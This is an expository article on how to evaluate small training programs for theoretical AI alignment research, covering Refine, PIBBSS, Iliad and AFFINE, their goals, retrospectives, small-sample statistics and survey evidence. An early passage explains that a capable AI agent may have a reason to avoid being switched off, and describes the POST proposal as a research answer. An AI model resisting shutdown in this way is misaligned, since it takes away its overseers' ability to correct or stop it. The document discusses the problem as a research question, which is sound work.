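# Evaluating the Outcomes of Small Training Programs in Theoretical AI Alignment Research

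## What small theory programs do and why their results are hard to judge

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers and users intend. Much of it consists of experiments on existing models. A smaller group of people does theoretical alignment research, also called conceptual research. They define concepts, build arguments and prove results, often about systems more capable than any in use. Since 2022 a few organisations have run short programs to train people for this work. Each program takes a selected cohort of five to about thirty people through a fellowship, an incubator or a seminar, usually for one to three months. Several organisers have published a retrospective, a report on a finished cohort in which they try to judge whether the program worked. They have found this difficult, partly because of the kind of research involved and partly because the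 cohorts are so small.

### What the research asks

One question in the field is how to build an AI agent, a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, that does useful work and still lets people switch it off. Most goals are easier to reach if the agent keeps running, so a capable agent has a reason to avoid the off switch even if nobody intended that. A theorist defines mathematically what it means for an agent to prefer one course of events to another, looks for preferences under which resisting shutdown gains the agent nothing, and tries to prove that they have no loopholes. One proposal, known as POST, gives the agent preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that a longer run never counts as better than a shorter one. Even with a proof, people may still ask whether such agents work in practice. When Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in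 alignment, published course materials in 2026, a reader of its post asked for concrete examples of POST agents doing well at real tasks "while remaining shutdownable".

In his Carnegie Mellon University slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Vincent Conitzer asks the more basic question of whether agents are a good abstraction for thinking about AI and, if so, what "agent" means. No experiment settles this. A researcher can propose a definition, but it takes colleagues some years to find out whether it helps them reason.

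### The programs

Refine ran once, from August to October 2022, with five participants. Conjecture, an AI safety company with offices in London, hosted it, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grantmaker, paid for it. Participants received a stipend, travel and housing. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) describes a plan for two weeks of reading and debate on the history of science and on how one can know anything about alignment, followed by ten weeks of repeated rounds of developing ideas. In each round, a participant would propose an idea and discuss its assumptions, interesting parts and limits with the organiser, Adam Shimi, then either write it up and drop it or pursue the questions the discussion raised. A few weeks after the program ended, Shimi announced in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that the company planned no further cohort.

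The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics and philosophy with alignment mentors for about three months. The first run, in summer 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. According to PIBBSS, the fellows did a six-week reading group, then twelve weeks of research with two retreats, on $3,000 a month. Some of their projects concerned present-day machine learning, so the fellowship is only partly a theory program. The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence but kept the old name for the fellowship. For summer 2026, in London, it offered $4,000 a month plus housing support. It planned a first winter cohort of about 20 in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS (2026) counts more than 73 alumni.

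Iliad entered the field through a joint pilot with PIBBSS, a six-week residency for mathematicians and physicists with stipends of $6,000 to $15,000 (*Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, 2025). In 2026 the pilot became two programs, the taught Iliad Intensive and the three-month, mentored Iliad Fellowship (Iliad, *Announcing*, 2026). The Intensive normally lasts four weeks, from ten to six on weekdays, with a new module each day. One of its 20 modules covers agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is. The April cohort had 16 people out of 40 applicants, and Iliad gave each of them $5,000 for travel and housing. The Fellowship supports research in applied mathematics. Its autumn cohort was scheduled for 7 September to 4 December, with an allowance of $6,000 a month (Iliad, *Announcing*, 2026). Three more cohorts were to start in October, November and December, with the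 last ending on 5 March 2027 (Iliad, 2026).

AFFINE is a free, month-long residential seminar that first ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 in a Czech chateau, with thirty participants. As AFFINE describes it, a participant picks a topic that may matter for aligning a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), reads and talks about it, and then teaches it to someone else. Participants could use an app to list the topics they were willing to explain. The organisers did not ask for new research. After an influx of applications, Bagiński and Roberts, in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, invited others to join remotely. In *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), a public funding proposal, AFFINE requested $179,520 to prepare and run the month, and a private funder covered it. That is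 about $6,000 per residential participant. The stipends alone for the first PIBBSS fellowship would come to about as much as AFFINE's full request, if all 20 fellows drew them for three months. AFFINE plans a second seminar for January 2027 and also wants to start a longer fellowship.

### From selection to research progress

A funder of one of these cohorts hopes it will eventually make AI less dangerous. The funding would do this through a series of events, each of which depends on the one before.

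| Link | What an evaluator can see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who applied, who got in, what they had done before | Before the start |
| Learning | Participants' own reports, mentors' impressions | By the last weeks |
| First output | Forum posts, talks, draft papers | From the last weeks to about a year later |
| Later career | Jobs, grants, doctoral places | One to five years |
| Research progress | Whether other researchers use a definition or build on a proof | Several years, and open to dispute |
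| Effect on AI risk | Nothing directly | Perhaps never |

Most of these programs are too young to evaluate on the outcomes in the lower half of the table. In December 2026, an evaluator of AFFINE or Iliad's programs can study little beyond selection, learning and some early output. Only Refine and the early PIBBSS cohorts are old enough for participants' careers to be useful evidence.

Small programs can also be useful in ways that an evaluator who looks only at research would miss. AFFINE's proposal also aimed to produce people who could explain the alignment problem to governments and people who could start organisations once money is plentiful. Some participants did not want to be researchers, which AFFINE's organisers first saw as a flaw and later as a benefit. PIBBSS hoped to build links between alignment and other sciences, and most of the mentors who answered its survey thought the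 fellowship had been a good use of their time.

Even the early, visible outcomes of a program are easy to misread because of selection effects, where a good result comes from admitting people who would have done well anyway. Theory programs are prone to this because they look for people who are already able. Iliad mainly looks for mathematical expertise, which typically means a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Two of Refine's five participants had dealt closely with the alignment field before they arrived, and two more had thought about it a good deal on their own. Shimi reported that established researchers found the participants' grasp of the problem deep, but he added in a footnote that some participants had already been working in alignment.

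Because research progress comes so late, evaluators rely on proxy measures, which are countable things that stand in for that progress. For a training program, the usual proxies are posts, papers and job placements. Participants who know about these counts may work towards them, which makes the counts less reliable. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researched alignment for about seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, raised this concern in a comment on AFFINE's proposal. The organisers had planned showcases where participants would present what they had learned, and he feared a pressure to "publish or perish". Shimi had faced a similar problem at Refine. He needed to judge the participants but thought that constant judgement wears people down, so Conjecture evaluated them during selection and at the final review, and tried not to in the three months between.

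Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. If a participant would otherwise have joined another fellowship, started a doctorate or studied alone for a year, the program's impact is only what it added beyond that alternative. Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024. He had been a programmer, and on his way into the field he also taught himself, helped to build a public information site and entered hackathons. AFFINE may exist because of the PIBBSS fellowship, or he might have founded something like it anyway. Nobody can observe what he would have done without the fellowship.

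### Four recurring difficulties

Small theory programs are slow to produce results. Benson-Tilsen thinks that learning to approach the core of the alignment problem probably takes several years, with sparse feedback, and he urged funders to pay for a year after the seminar because what participants learned in one month might otherwise be wasted. AFFINE's organisers thought it "very likely" that none of their fellows would produce clearly promising research, even in a full-year program. If they are right, a good program is hard to tell from a useless one after twelve months, because neither will have produced much. Organisers decide before then whether to continue. Conjecture gave up on further Refine cohorts within weeks of the first one's end. PIBBSS applied for money to run its fellowship again while conceding that it was "largely too early to tell" whether people from distant fields would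 stay in alignment.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as progress. AFFINE's organisers think the field has not yet stated its core problems satisfactorily. On that view, a neat result produced in three months suggests that its author accepted somebody else's framing too early, whereas someone who thinks the existing framings are good enough would call it a success. The organisers also argue that finding the right question is the scarce skill, because AI models are getting very good at well-specified technical problems.

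The disagreement extends to how people should be trained. When AFFINE published its proposal, the researcher Johannes C. Mayer objected that people often study existing work to escape the hard problem, because it is clearer how to work through a textbook than how to work through a confusion. Bagiński replied that people need to know which lines of thought have already failed, and why. Richard Ngo, another researcher, liked the project but wanted participants to leave with a sense of why alignment is interesting, and thought that persuading them of its difficulty often does harm. He also doubted that choosing good team players is a way to find outstanding scientists. All three later took part in the seminar, Mayer and Ngo as mentors, and they might well judge its participants by different standards.

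The cohorts are so small that an effective program can appear to fail by chance. Refine's organiser judged that none of its five participants had met its goal of becoming researchers with new agendas of their own. Even if the program had been quite effective, giving each participant an independent one in five chance of meeting that goal, the probability of all five missing would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. With 20 participants it would be about 1 percent, which is a reason to combine cohorts. But organisers change programs between runs, as they should, so the combined results would come from somewhat different programs. AFFINE, for example, intends to give its next seminar a clearer mission, a different curriculum and fewer scheduled sessions.

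Most of a small program's value may come from a few participants. After its first fellowship, PIBBSS suspected that much of the benefit would be "hits-based", a funders' term for an approach in which a rare large success makes up for many attempts that achieve little. Shimi went further with Refine, hoping for more people like John Wentworth, Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, each known for their own research agenda. A cohort's average results are a poor measure of such a program. If each participant has a 1 in 20 chance of being exceptional, a cohort of 20 has no exceptional participants about 36 percent of the time, and a cohort of five has none about 77 percent of the time. When a cohort of five does include one, its success rate looks at least four times as high as the true rate. Among 73 people, the number of PIBBSS alumni, the chance of finding none falls to about 2 percent, but the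 fellowship changed as it accumulated those alumni, moving from an optional shared office in Prague to a base in London and raising its stipend by a third.

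## Judging a program against the goal it set

The organiser of one small cohort can at least compare its outcome with the program's goal. Before the cohort starts, the organisers write down the goal and what would count as a participant meeting it, such as holding a research grant a year later. After the cohort ends, someone counts how many participants met that definition, for example three out of twelve. The method needs no comparison group, and the organisers cannot easily dismiss a bad result because they chose the goal themselves.

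### Refine's goal and its score

Refine's goal came from a diagnosis of the field that Conjecture published in July 2022, just before the cohort began. Adam Shimi thought that no existing approach to alignment would give a full solution, so the field needed more people working from different angles. But newcomers mostly learned from established researchers and picked up their assumptions, while those who worked alone got almost no feedback. Shimi also thought that people put off conceptual research for bad reasons, such as believing they first had to read all the earlier work or master machine learning. Refine would therefore offer plenty of feedback from a generalist, at first Shimi himself, who would not assign research directions.

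The goal was to produce conceptual researchers with "their own radically different agendas", rather than recruits for existing ones. An agenda here is a connected set of questions that a researcher pursues for years. Shimi did not define how different an agenda had to be, either in the plan or in the retrospective. He turned the goal into admission criteria by looking for very resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking, but these criteria don't help in scoring participants afterwards. For the final evaluation, he recruited five established researchers: Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth. Each agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. This was a useful outside check, though it may favor conventional ideas over radically different ones that baffle the experts.

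Conjecture published the retrospective on 24 November 2022. In it, Shimi sorted the five participants by what they were doing after the program. The last two columns of the table below are based on easier goals, which he did not use.

| After the program | Participants | Radically different agenda | Own research direction | Active in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a research bet of their own, close to established approaches | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
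| Still building a research bet | 1 | No | Not yet | Yes |
| Had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping the field grow) | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly | 1 | No | No | Not yet |
| Score | 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Zero, two or four of the five participants succeeded, depending on the goal. When recruiting, Shimi had described a less ambitious goal, that participants would finish with an idea worth another six months of work and promising enough to attract funding. Two of the five might have met it. He kept to the harder goal and wrote that the pilot had failed by that measure.

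Shimi also listed what had gone well. Participants had published about 25 posts, some of which excited him, on the Alignment Forum, a public website for alignment research. They had become more productive and met many researchers, and all five highly recommended the program in an exit survey. Shimi had learned a lot about management, and he expected most of the participants, if not all, to make relevant contributions eventually. He had set no target for any of this, so a reader cannot tell whether five posts per person in three months is a good result. An organiser who looks for benefits afterwards will nearly always find some, and Shimi's retrospective is informative because he did not count them when he scored the program.

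Shimi, who had designed and taught the program, alone decided what counted as radically different. Organisers usually have reasons to be generous, so a result of zero is more believable than a five would have been. But by November Shimi wanted to return to his own research and had little use for a flattering result. The retrospective mentions feedback from alignment researchers, some of it negative, but does not report whether the five judges found the research exciting, which would have been the best check on his judgment.

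### Shimi's explanations

Shimi traced the failure to recruitment, selection and teaching. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat servers used by effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and rationalists, an overlapping online community interested in reasoning and in risks from AI. The applicants were much alike. He wrote that Refine was never going to attract a linguist or a sociologist without targeted outreach. He thought every training program he knew of shared the problem, including PIBBSS, which had gathered a more varied cohort but had trouble with the social sciences.

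On selection, he concluded that people need four traits to do independent conceptual work straight after a program. They must want to start as soon as possible, cope with the emotional and material strain of working independently, generate their own ideas, and be able to make mistakes and learn from them. Most of his participants were strong on most of these, but each fell short on at least one.

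He criticized the teaching because participants spent most of their time discussing two of his own frameworks and getting feedback on their ideas. He would now begin with exercises, such as having participants map out how their work could lead to a solution, and have them look for as many holes as possible in existing models of alignment. He would also give them a broad overview of current research early on. He thought participants did end up understanding the problem deeply, but that if they had done so sooner, their mentor would have spent less effort translating their ideas into something relevant to alignment.

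These explanations are plausible, but one run with five people cannot show which are right. They are also in tension with each other. In July Shimi had warned that learning the field from established researchers narrows how newcomers see it, and that newcomers need only a few key ideas. By November he wanted to teach much more of the field at the start. Surveying many approaches probably narrows people less than training in one, but it might still have made participants less unusual as well as more competent. The goal also called for researchers who were both independent and unusual, but his four traits concern only independence, so finding unusual people would have been left to the outreach.

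Shimi then questioned the goal itself. New researchers with new agendas are useful only if some of them work out what has to happen to solve alignment, and he came to think that training them leaves this question to somebody else. He could accept that if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own. But he led a team at Conjecture that worked on this question, and he thought he was worse at field-building than almost any field-builder he knew. Few programs had spent much time on conceptual alignment when he conceived Refine, but by the end of 2022 there were PIBBSS and SERI MATS (now MATS), a larger program that pairs each participant with a mentor. Shimi told a commenter on Conjecture's retrospective that the main thing MATS would not do was reach very different kinds of people, and that PIBBSS might. So the zero was only part of the case for stopping. Even if all five participants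 had met the goal, an organiser could still decide, as Shimi nearly did, that the goal was wrong.

### What zero out of five can show

Zero successes out of five is weak evidence about the program. Suppose again that each participant has the same independent chance *p* of meeting the goal, so that all five miss with probability (1 − *p*)⁵. If the true success rate is 10 percent, that probability is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Yet a 10 percent rate would be a remarkable success for Refine, because it would mean one new agenda for every ten people who spent three months there.

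An evaluator can also ask how high the true success rate could be before zero successes would be surprising. The usual standard is the rate at which a zero would occur only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05 gives a rate of about 45 percent. Medical statisticians use the same calculation for small pilot trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the general formula as 1 − α^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of patients and α is the accepted risk of setting the limit too low. The limit for Refine falls to 37 percent with an α of 10 percent and to 24 percent with an α of 25 percent, so even an evaluator willing to be wrong one time in four could not rule out a true success rate of one in five.

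If half of all participants were going to found new agendas, a cohort of five would score zero only about 3 percent of the time, so Refine's score is a good reason to abandon that expectation. The score is much weaker evidence for telling a nearly useless program from a good one. A cohort of five would score zero 95 percent of the time if the true success rate were 1 percent, and 33 percent of the time if it were 20 percent. A zero is therefore about three times as likely from the nearly useless program, which should shift a reader's opinion but not settle it. To rule out a 10 percent success rate at the usual 5 percent significance level, an evaluator would need 29 participants in a row without a success, or about six cohorts of Refine's size.

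These figures understate the uncertainty because the five participants' outcomes were not independent. They had the same mentor and took part in the same discussions. If the teaching held all of them back, the cohort is closer to one observation than five. Judges could also disagree about whether a research bet is "not radically different" from established work. If another judge had passed one of the two participants with research bets, the score would have been one out of five. With the 5 percent standard applied at each end, that result fits any true rate from about 1 to 66 percent.

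Shimi scored the participants within weeks of the program's end, when one of them was still developing a research direction. This was a harsher test than the goal required, because the zero shows only that no one had a radically different agenda that soon. Shimi also had nothing to compare the result with. When a commenter asked for statistics on earlier SERI MATS cohorts or other programs for conceptual researchers, Shimi knew of none.

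### AFFINE's goals

AFFINE's organisers warned in advance that the program was unlikely to produce promising research, and their funding proposal named three other goals: more people able to attempt parts of a solution to alignment, more people who can explain the problem to governments without doing harm, and people who can start sensible organisations once funding is abundant. They would call it a "disappointing failure" if the program ended without any promising people who understood the alignment problem deeply. They thought the most likely causes would be recruiting the wrong people or supporting them poorly. As precautions, they planned a large pool of mentors, a full-time staff member to help participants through demotivation and distress, and continuous assessment by Mateusz Bagiński of how the program was going for each person.

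They deserve credit for describing failure in advance, but they did not say how many participants had to understand the problem, how deeply, or who would judge. They did put numbers on other things, estimating that the seminar alone would deliver 44 percent of the value of the whole plan, and the seminar with a minimal year-long fellowship 70 percent. A similar estimate about people, such as "we expect ten of the thirty to reach this level", would have given the main goal a threshold that the program could fail to meet.

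The goals in the proposal also differed from the ones the organisers had in mind. They had listed producing people who can explain the problem to governments as a goal, yet at first they saw some participants' preference for governance or communication work as a flaw. An evaluator using the proposal would have counted these participants as successes from the first day. The organisers' opinion of them changed during the program, and no evaluator could have known which opinion to use.

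AFFINE came closest to setting a testable goal in its call for applicants, where it said the main purpose was to give newcomers a deep understanding of some large pieces of the problem. It also published a draft list of "learning outcomes", the topics that participants would study and then teach. Mentors could have asked participants, at the start and again at the end, to explain why the known approaches to a topic fail. The organisers reported no such check, and they told participants that nobody would judge them by the number of concepts they had learned.

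AFFINE's stated goal changed again after the seminar, and each version was harder to check than the last. In their retrospective, the organisers suggested that the only reasonable measure of success would be how far participants had been able to think freely, without worrying about output. They said, "We can't measure that", but believed they had achieved it. As a sign, they pointed to the many whiteboards participants filled while not writing or reading papers. They also reported high survey ratings, though they told readers that the numbers did not matter. When they applied for money to prepare a second seminar, they cited the "overwhelmingly positive" reaction of participants and visiting mentors as evidence. In a later statement of purpose, AFFINE said it wants to keep the field's least settled questions alive against incentives that reward output.

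The organisers believe the field has not yet stated its core problems properly. Funders and colleagues reward legible output, meaning work that an outsider can find, read and assess, and most training programs want it within months. The organisers argue that in an unsettled field, the only dependable way to produce such work that quickly is to accept an existing framework and solve problems within it. This draws newcomers who might have done foundational work towards easier and less important questions. If the organisers are right, an evaluator who counts papers after three months will give the best marks to the programs that do the most harm to foundational research.

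The argument is a good reason not to count early papers, but it is still possible to check whether participants felt free to think. AFFINE's organisers evidently did. In a comment on the version of the retrospective that AFFINE posted on the forum LessWrong, an attendee wrote that halfway through the month the organisers called a mandatory meeting and told everyone to stop, because participants were concentrating far too much on legible output. So the organisers could see that they weren't meeting their aim, and they changed the program. They could have checked again in the same way in the last week. They could also have asked participants anonymously whether they had chosen topics to please anyone, or had an outsider sit in on conversations in the second and fourth weeks. The belief that they "ultimately got there" would then rest on more than the organisers' impressions and the whiteboards.

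It is harder to judge whether the freedom did any good. If a participant thinks freely for a month and then produces nothing for three years, AFFINE's organisers can say that foundational work is slow, and if the participant produces a paper within six months, they can worry that it came too soon. No result could count against the seminar unless its defenders say when a lack of new frameworks among its alumni would do so, perhaps after five years.

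### The residency's funding target

The six-week residency that PIBBSS and Iliad ran in London from 5 January to 13 February 2026 had a much plainer goal. According to PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026*, residents were meant to continue their research afterwards by winning philanthropic money, either to start research groups or to support other projects. Each resident would finish with a full research proposal. Iliad would then help submit it to outside funders, including the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the British government's AI Security Institute, to seek 6 to 24 months of support.

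An outsider could score this goal from a list of grants, since each funding decision is a yes or no made by people who did not run the residency. Evaluators would have a result within a year or so, much earlier than they could judge the research. But PIBBSS and Iliad did not say what share of residents should succeed or by when, and "other research projects" could mean projects at PIBBSS, in academia or done independently.

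Winning a grant also depends on much besides the residency. The organisers told applicants that funding for academics moving into alignment was vast, and they were looking for people with doctorates or equivalent research experience. Many such people could have won a grant without the residency, and more would in a year when funders were generous. Iliad's help with applications also raises the count. That is fine if the aim is to keep people in the field, but a grant won with that help is little evidence of how well someone learned to do research. Most importantly, a resident could meet the target by joining an established line of work. Several of the directions offered were already well developed and might involve working with existing teams. Shimi counted two Refine participants as misses because they stayed close to established approaches, but they would have met the residency's target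 if they had won grants.

The organisers have not published a result against the target. In its *Announcement*, Iliad described the Intensive and the Fellowship as the next stage of the residency and hoped that three months would give fellows time for "substantial research outputs". It gave no count of residents who had won funding, and it was probably too early for one, since applications for the first Intensive closed on 6 March, three weeks after the residency ended. But the goal had already changed from grants to research output, and Iliad did not define "substantial". When it added three more fellowship cohorts later in the year, it announced places, dates and deadlines but no target for what fellows should achieve. It explained that the sooner people join the field, the better, and by that standard it could claim success just by enrolling them.

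### Goals that a theory program can miss

For a theory program, a testable goal has to describe something that could happen to one participant, set a date late enough for it to happen, and name someone other than the organisers to judge whether it did. The organisers also need to write down, before the cohort starts, what number would disappoint them. Refine had most of what it needed to set such a goal. Shimi could have asked his five outside judges to read each participant's work a year after the program and say whether any existing agenda already covered its main question. He could have written in July that he hoped for one new agenda from every ten people and would reconsider if the first thirty produced none. A single cohort could not have tested that hope, and stating it would have made that clear from the start.

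Learning goals suit shorter programs better because they can be checked sooner. AFFINE could use its list of topics for this, if a mentor who had not taught a participant asked the questions. A participant who explains a topic well in May may not go on to do original work. But if participants could not explain the topics, that would be the failure the organisers feared most, and they would learn of it before planning a second seminar.

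A program's goal can distort the research its participants do. In a program that rewards radically different agendas, someone may prefer an odd idea to a correct one. Residents who know that the goal is to win a grant have a reason to write what funders already like. In a comment on AFFINE's proposal, Sandy Tanwisuth, who had worked with several AI safety organisations, wrote that pressure to produce measurable results had hurt Tanwisuth's own research, and that a field that optimises for what it can measure now may neglect exploratory work. Shimi tried to limit the pressure by postponing it. Partway through the program, Refine announced that participants were concentrating on generating and revising ideas and paying less attention to legibility, which would matter much more in October, the final month.

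Leaving the goal unstated does not remove the pressure on participants. AFFINE's organisers found that participants did not believe them when they said that nobody would judge output, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to tell them outright that the goal was ambitious theoretical work, nothing empirical, on problems where they could not expect to make much headway in a month. If organisers do not name a goal, participants will guess one, probably writing papers. This suggests stating the goal publicly but having outsiders judge the results later, with no prize for participants depending on the judgment. AFFINE's fellowship plan shows why this is difficult. The organisers planned to choose about ten people for a year-long fellowship partly by how well they collaborated, which gave every participant a reason to be seen collaborating.

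Judging a program against its goal can also expose its organisers to criticism. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a long criticism of Conjecture published online in June 2023, gave Refine two sentences. One concluded from Shimi's retrospective that the project did not seem to have achieved its goals. The critique did not mention the posts, the survey or the small number of participants. AFFINE's organisers admitted many mistakes in their retrospective, but they gave no score that a critic could repeat.

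## Participant ratings and expert judgement

Refine's organiser judged that none of the five participants had met the program's goal, yet all five highly recommended the program in its exit survey. Organisers send exit surveys in the last days of a program or some weeks later, usually to ask how strongly participants would recommend it, what they gained from it and what should change. Some surveys also ask what participants would have done without the program, which they may not know. Organisers like surveys because the answers are easy to collect and arrive before they have to decide on another cohort. Mentors and outside experts can also give ratings. They know more about research than the participants do, but they often disagree with each other.

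### What participants report

AFFINE's organisers reported survey results about a month after the seminar ended. On a scale of one to ten, participants gave average ratings of 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their model of the alignment problem, 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity and 8.1 for its effect on their mental state. On average they were still in contact with 7.3 people from the seminar, and they would consider asking more than ten for a small favor such as reviewing a post.

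The organisers warned that anyone who focuses on such numbers for long enough will "reward-hack" themselves. In machine learning, reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. An organiser trying to raise the recommendation score could probably do it with better food and more free afternoons, and might not notice that participants were learning less.

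The averages are also hard to interpret because the organisers published neither the spread of the answers nor the response rate. If all thirty participants answered, a mean of 9.1 could come from 27 people who gave a ten and three who gave a one. People who disliked a program may be less willing to fill in its survey. If only twenty people answered, with an average of 9.1, and the other ten would have given a six, the average for the whole cohort would be about 8.1. A seminar that already scores 9.1 has almost no room to show improvement the next time.

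The question about the alignment problem is the most closely related to research, but it measures how much participants' views changed, not whether those views improved. AFFINE's participants learned mostly from each other, so a persuasive mistake could have spread through the cohort and raised the score. The productivity rating is a forecast, since nobody can observe a long-term effect after one month.

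The number of contacts is the most reliable of AFFINE's results because participants counted people rather than rating an experience. If all 7.3 contacts were fellow participants, the average participant was still in touch with a quarter of the others. The organisers could ask again after a year to see how many contacts had become working relationships. PIBBSS counted three to five long-term collaborations among the fellows and mentors of its first cohort.

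Surveys are also a good way to learn about the working environment. In 2024 PIBBSS moved its fellowship into the London office of LISA, which houses AI safety researchers. Fellows told PIBBSS that they preferred working there to working at home, and that they liked the free meals and being around people absorbed in their work. They also wanted a more cohesive cohort, more support after the fellowship and more technical help with experiments. The organisers had cut the closing retreat to save money, and the feedback persuaded them that a clear end to the programme mattered more than they had thought. Organisers can learn what to change from complaints like these, but not from an average rating of 9.1.

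Participants often leave with more confidence, which may matter a lot in this field. Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, described meeting people who had given up on AI safety after one program rejected them. Chan, then at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, thought that newcomers predict their own research careers badly and that most take criticism too much to heart. Beth Barnes, who ran the center's evaluations project, told Chan about almost having a panic attack over the entrance test for a machine learning bootcamp. At the bootcamp, Barnes worked alongside people with a reputation for coding well and found that the gap was small. A program that keeps such a person in the field is useful, even if no research appears for years. But survey responses don't show whether participants' confidence is well founded or is keeping them in work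 that doesn't suit them.

High participant ratings are weak evidence of research progress, mainly because people will probably enjoy a month of good company, free meals and interesting conversation whether or not their ideas lead anywhere. Low ratings would be more informative, since people who found a program miserable or confusing are unlikely to continue the work it taught them.

### What mentors report

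Mentors see the research and can compare a fellow with other junior researchers they have known. After the first PIBBSS fellowship, 10 of the 14 mentors answered a survey. Six thought mentoring had been a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, two thought it equally good, and two thought it worse. Depending on the views of the four who did not answer, between 57 and 86 percent of all the mentors thought it at least as good.

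PIBBSS asked mentors different questions in 2024, so readers cannot use the two surveys to tell whether the fellowship improved. Six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at seven out of ten or higher, and eight of nine were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again. A majority found the mentoring more useful than their typical work. The public report does not give the total number of mentors, so readers cannot calculate the response rate. It also combines "pretty likely" with "somewhat likely", although mentors who chose the second answer may have been lukewarm.

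The 2022 question was better because mentors had to compare the fellowship with a real alternative. But mentors' time can be well spent for reasons unrelated to the fellow's progress. The mentors in PIBBSS's first cohort named three main benefits: developing their own thinking, meeting possible collaborators and making concrete research progress with the fellow. A fellow whose project failed might still have given a mentor a useful new perspective from biology or philosophy.

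One remark from a 2024 mentor is more informative than any of these scores. The mentor described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", meaning better than about 70 percent of papers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside AI models. Another specialist could read the paper and disagree with the ranking. Mentors of theoretical work would find such a comparison harder, because few papers address the same question and researchers do not agree on which of them are good.

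Mentors are not neutral either, since they agreed to take part, helped to shape the project, and may like the fellow and want the program to continue. Even well-placed judges can find it hard to count successes. After following the projects all summer, the organisers of the 2022 PIBBSS fellowship estimated that "at least 6–10" of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. The upper figure is about two-thirds higher than the lower one.

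### How well experts judge people

An expert with no connection to the program would avoid these conflicts of interest, but would know the participants less well. In his post, Chan argued that most judgments of new researchers rest on very little evidence. The University of California, Berkeley, for example, expects first-round reviewers for its AI doctorate to spend about ten minutes on each application. Almost everyone starts out with poor research ideas and improves with practice, so a newcomer's ideas are weak evidence of how good their judgment will become. Barnes added that a manager usually wants to know how fast someone is improving, which is harder to assess than skill. In the work trials that Barnes ran, people's performance also seemed to depend on whether they came to the office and how much attention Barnes gave them.

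The post has several stories of misjudged people. At a workshop in 2015, an organiser told Chan that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. Twice, a manager chose not to continue working with Barnes. These stories come from people who later did well, so they show that early judgments can be wrong but not how often.

Chan had ratings from a senior researcher who wished to remain anonymous. This researcher listed people they had met before 2021 and focused on 60 who had been junior at the time and already motivated by AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed when they met, then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what the person had done since. Most ratings fell between five and eight on a ten-point scale.

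The average change was 0.05 points, so the researcher's first ratings had been neither too generous nor too harsh overall. The standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points, nearly half the range the researcher mostly used. High first ratings tended to stay the same or drop slightly, while low ones varied more and tended to rise. The two people who now seemed most promising had first struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

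A spread of 1.37 is large enough to change the order of participants who start close together. If one participant starts at seven and another at six, and their ratings then change independently, following a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the difference between the two changes has a standard deviation of 1.37 × √2, or about 1.94 points. The lower-rated participant overtakes the other if this difference exceeds one point, or about 0.52 standard deviations, which happens about 30 percent of the time. The probability is about 15 percent for participants who start two points apart and about 6 percent for those who start three points apart, the whole width of the range where most ratings fell.

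The real chance of a reversal could be higher or lower. Low ratings tended to rise and high ones to fall, which narrows the gap between two people and makes a reversal more likely than the example assumes. The researcher also warned that the first ratings were guesses made years afterwards. Someone who knows that a person has done well may remember having been impressed, which would make the early ratings look more accurate than they were. Random errors in memory could have had the opposite effect. The later ratings are also the same researcher's opinions, shaped by the same preferences about what good research looks like.

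Whether a panel would solve the problem depends on where the changes come from. If they come entirely from a single judge's errors, and five judges make independent errors of the same size, averaging their ratings cuts the chance of a reversal in the one-point example from 30 percent to about 12 percent. If they happen because some people improve faster than anyone could have foreseen, averaging does not help. The 60 ratings do not distinguish between these explanations. The result about the two top people is the most discouraging one for programs that hope for one or two exceptional researchers, though a mentor who has worked with someone for three months has far more evidence than a judge has after a single meeting.

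### How well experts judge research ideas

Judges could grade the work that participants hand in instead of predicting their careers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) measured how much AI safety researchers agree about research proposals. They wanted to test AI models as judges, but first had to find out how reliable the human judges were.

The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship at Anthropic, an AI company. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team settled on 45 of them. The model then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each question. All of them were for empirical research rather than theory. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal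 from one to five and recorded their confidence in the scores as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues compared each judge's preference between two proposals with those of the two judges in the other pair, who had not joined the discussion. Two judges choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Judge's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
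|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

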